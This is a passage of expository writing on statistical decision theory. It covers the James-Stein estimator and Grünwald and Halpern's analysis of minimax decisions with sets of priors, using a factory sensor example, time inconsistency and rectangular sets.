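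The same idea leads to the James-Stein estimator for numbers that can take any value. Suppose the learner assumes that the numbers come from a normal prior with mean zero and unknown variance. The Bayes estimate then shrinks each measurement towards zero by a factor that the learner can estimate from T, the sum of the squared measurements. The James-Stein estimator multiplies each of the n measurements by 1 − (n − 2)/T. With 100 measurements and T = 200, the factor is 0.51. For three or more numbers, the estimator dominates the measurements themselves in total squared error, even if the normal prior is wrong. Koenker and Gu also describe methods that estimate the whole prior from the data, without assuming that it is normal.

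### When the opponent may choose again

A learner with one prior makes the same decisions whether it plans before seeing the data or waits and updates its beliefs. With a set of priors, the decisions can differ. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) attributes the difference to when the opponent chooses a distribution from the set.

Suppose a factory knows that 70% of its parts work. A new sensor lights up for half of the parts, but nobody has recorded how the light relates to whether a part works. Let Y = 1 if a part works and X = 1 if the light is on. The learner observes X and guesses Y, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The set contains every joint distribution of X and Y with P(Y = 1) = 0.7 and P(X = 1) = 0.5.

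If the opponent has to choose the distribution before anyone sees the light, the learner can ignore the light and always guess that the part works. This guess is wrong 30% of the time, however the light and the parts are related. No rule can guarantee a lower error rate, because the light might be unrelated to whether a part works.

Now suppose the opponent chooses after seeing the light. Given that the light is on, the probability that the part works can be anything from 0.4 to 1, because the parts with the light off can make up the difference. The same range applies when the light is off. A learner who guesses "works" can be wrong up to 60% of the time, and one who guesses "broken" can always be wrong. The lowest error probability the learner can guarantee is 0.5, which it gets by flipping a fair coin.

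The opponent gains because its choices when the light is on and when it is off no longer have to come from the same distribution in the set. It can set the probability that a part works to 0.4 in both cases. No single distribution allows this, because only 40% of parts would then work, which contradicts what the factory knows.

The usual way to update a set of probabilities is to condition each member on the observation. A learner who does this and then guards against the worst case is preparing for the opponent who chooses after the observation. Before looking at the light, the learner prefers to guess "works". Afterwards it flips a coin, whatever the light showed. It knows in advance that it will change its mind, so it would pay not to see the light. Grünwald and Halpern call this time inconsistency, but they argue that there is no real inconsistency once we specify the game, because each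 plan is right against one opponent, both before and after the learner sees the light.

The two-coin game with one flip has the same problem. Suppose the prior probability of the first coin is between 0.2 and 0.8. The best plan made before the flip is to predict whatever the flip shows, which has an excess risk of 0.12. If the flip is a 1, the updated probability of the first coin is between 0.37 and 0.90. This range includes ½, so a learner that now guards against the worst updated prior guesses at random. It does the same after a 0. Its excess risk is therefore 0.2 on either coin, the same as without seeing the flip.

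This happens because after a 1 the learner guards against a prior that makes the first coin unlikely, and after a 0 it guards against one that makes the second coin unlikely. But the true prior can't depend on how the flip comes out. In ordinary learning problems, the distribution doesn't depend on the sample, so the learner should make its plan before it sees the data and keep to it, even when a different choice seems better under its updated set of probabilities.

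Updating first is correct if the opponent can respond to the observation, as when a fraudster sees the same warning light as the bank and can then decide what to do.

The two plans agree if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of a possible distribution for X with a possible distribution for Y given each value of X. Suppose the factory knows only that between 60% and 80% of parts work when the light is on, and between 60% and 90% when it is off, and either figure could go with the other. The learner should guess "works" both before and after it looks, and its error rate is at most 40%. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for a rectangular set, a rule that is minimax after updating is also minimax beforehand. The converse holds if every distribution in the set gives each observation a positive probability.

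A learner could therefore avoid the conflict by enlarging its set until it is rectangular. For the original sensor, it would allow the probability that a part works to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 in each case separately. This would make the learner consistent but worsen its guarantee from 0.3 to 0.5, because it would no longer use its knowledge that 70% of parts work. Ignoring the observation isn't always best either. In a variation on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses among doors and the host opens one, Grünwald and Halpern find that the best plan made in advance neither ignores what the contestant sees nor follows from conditioning on it.
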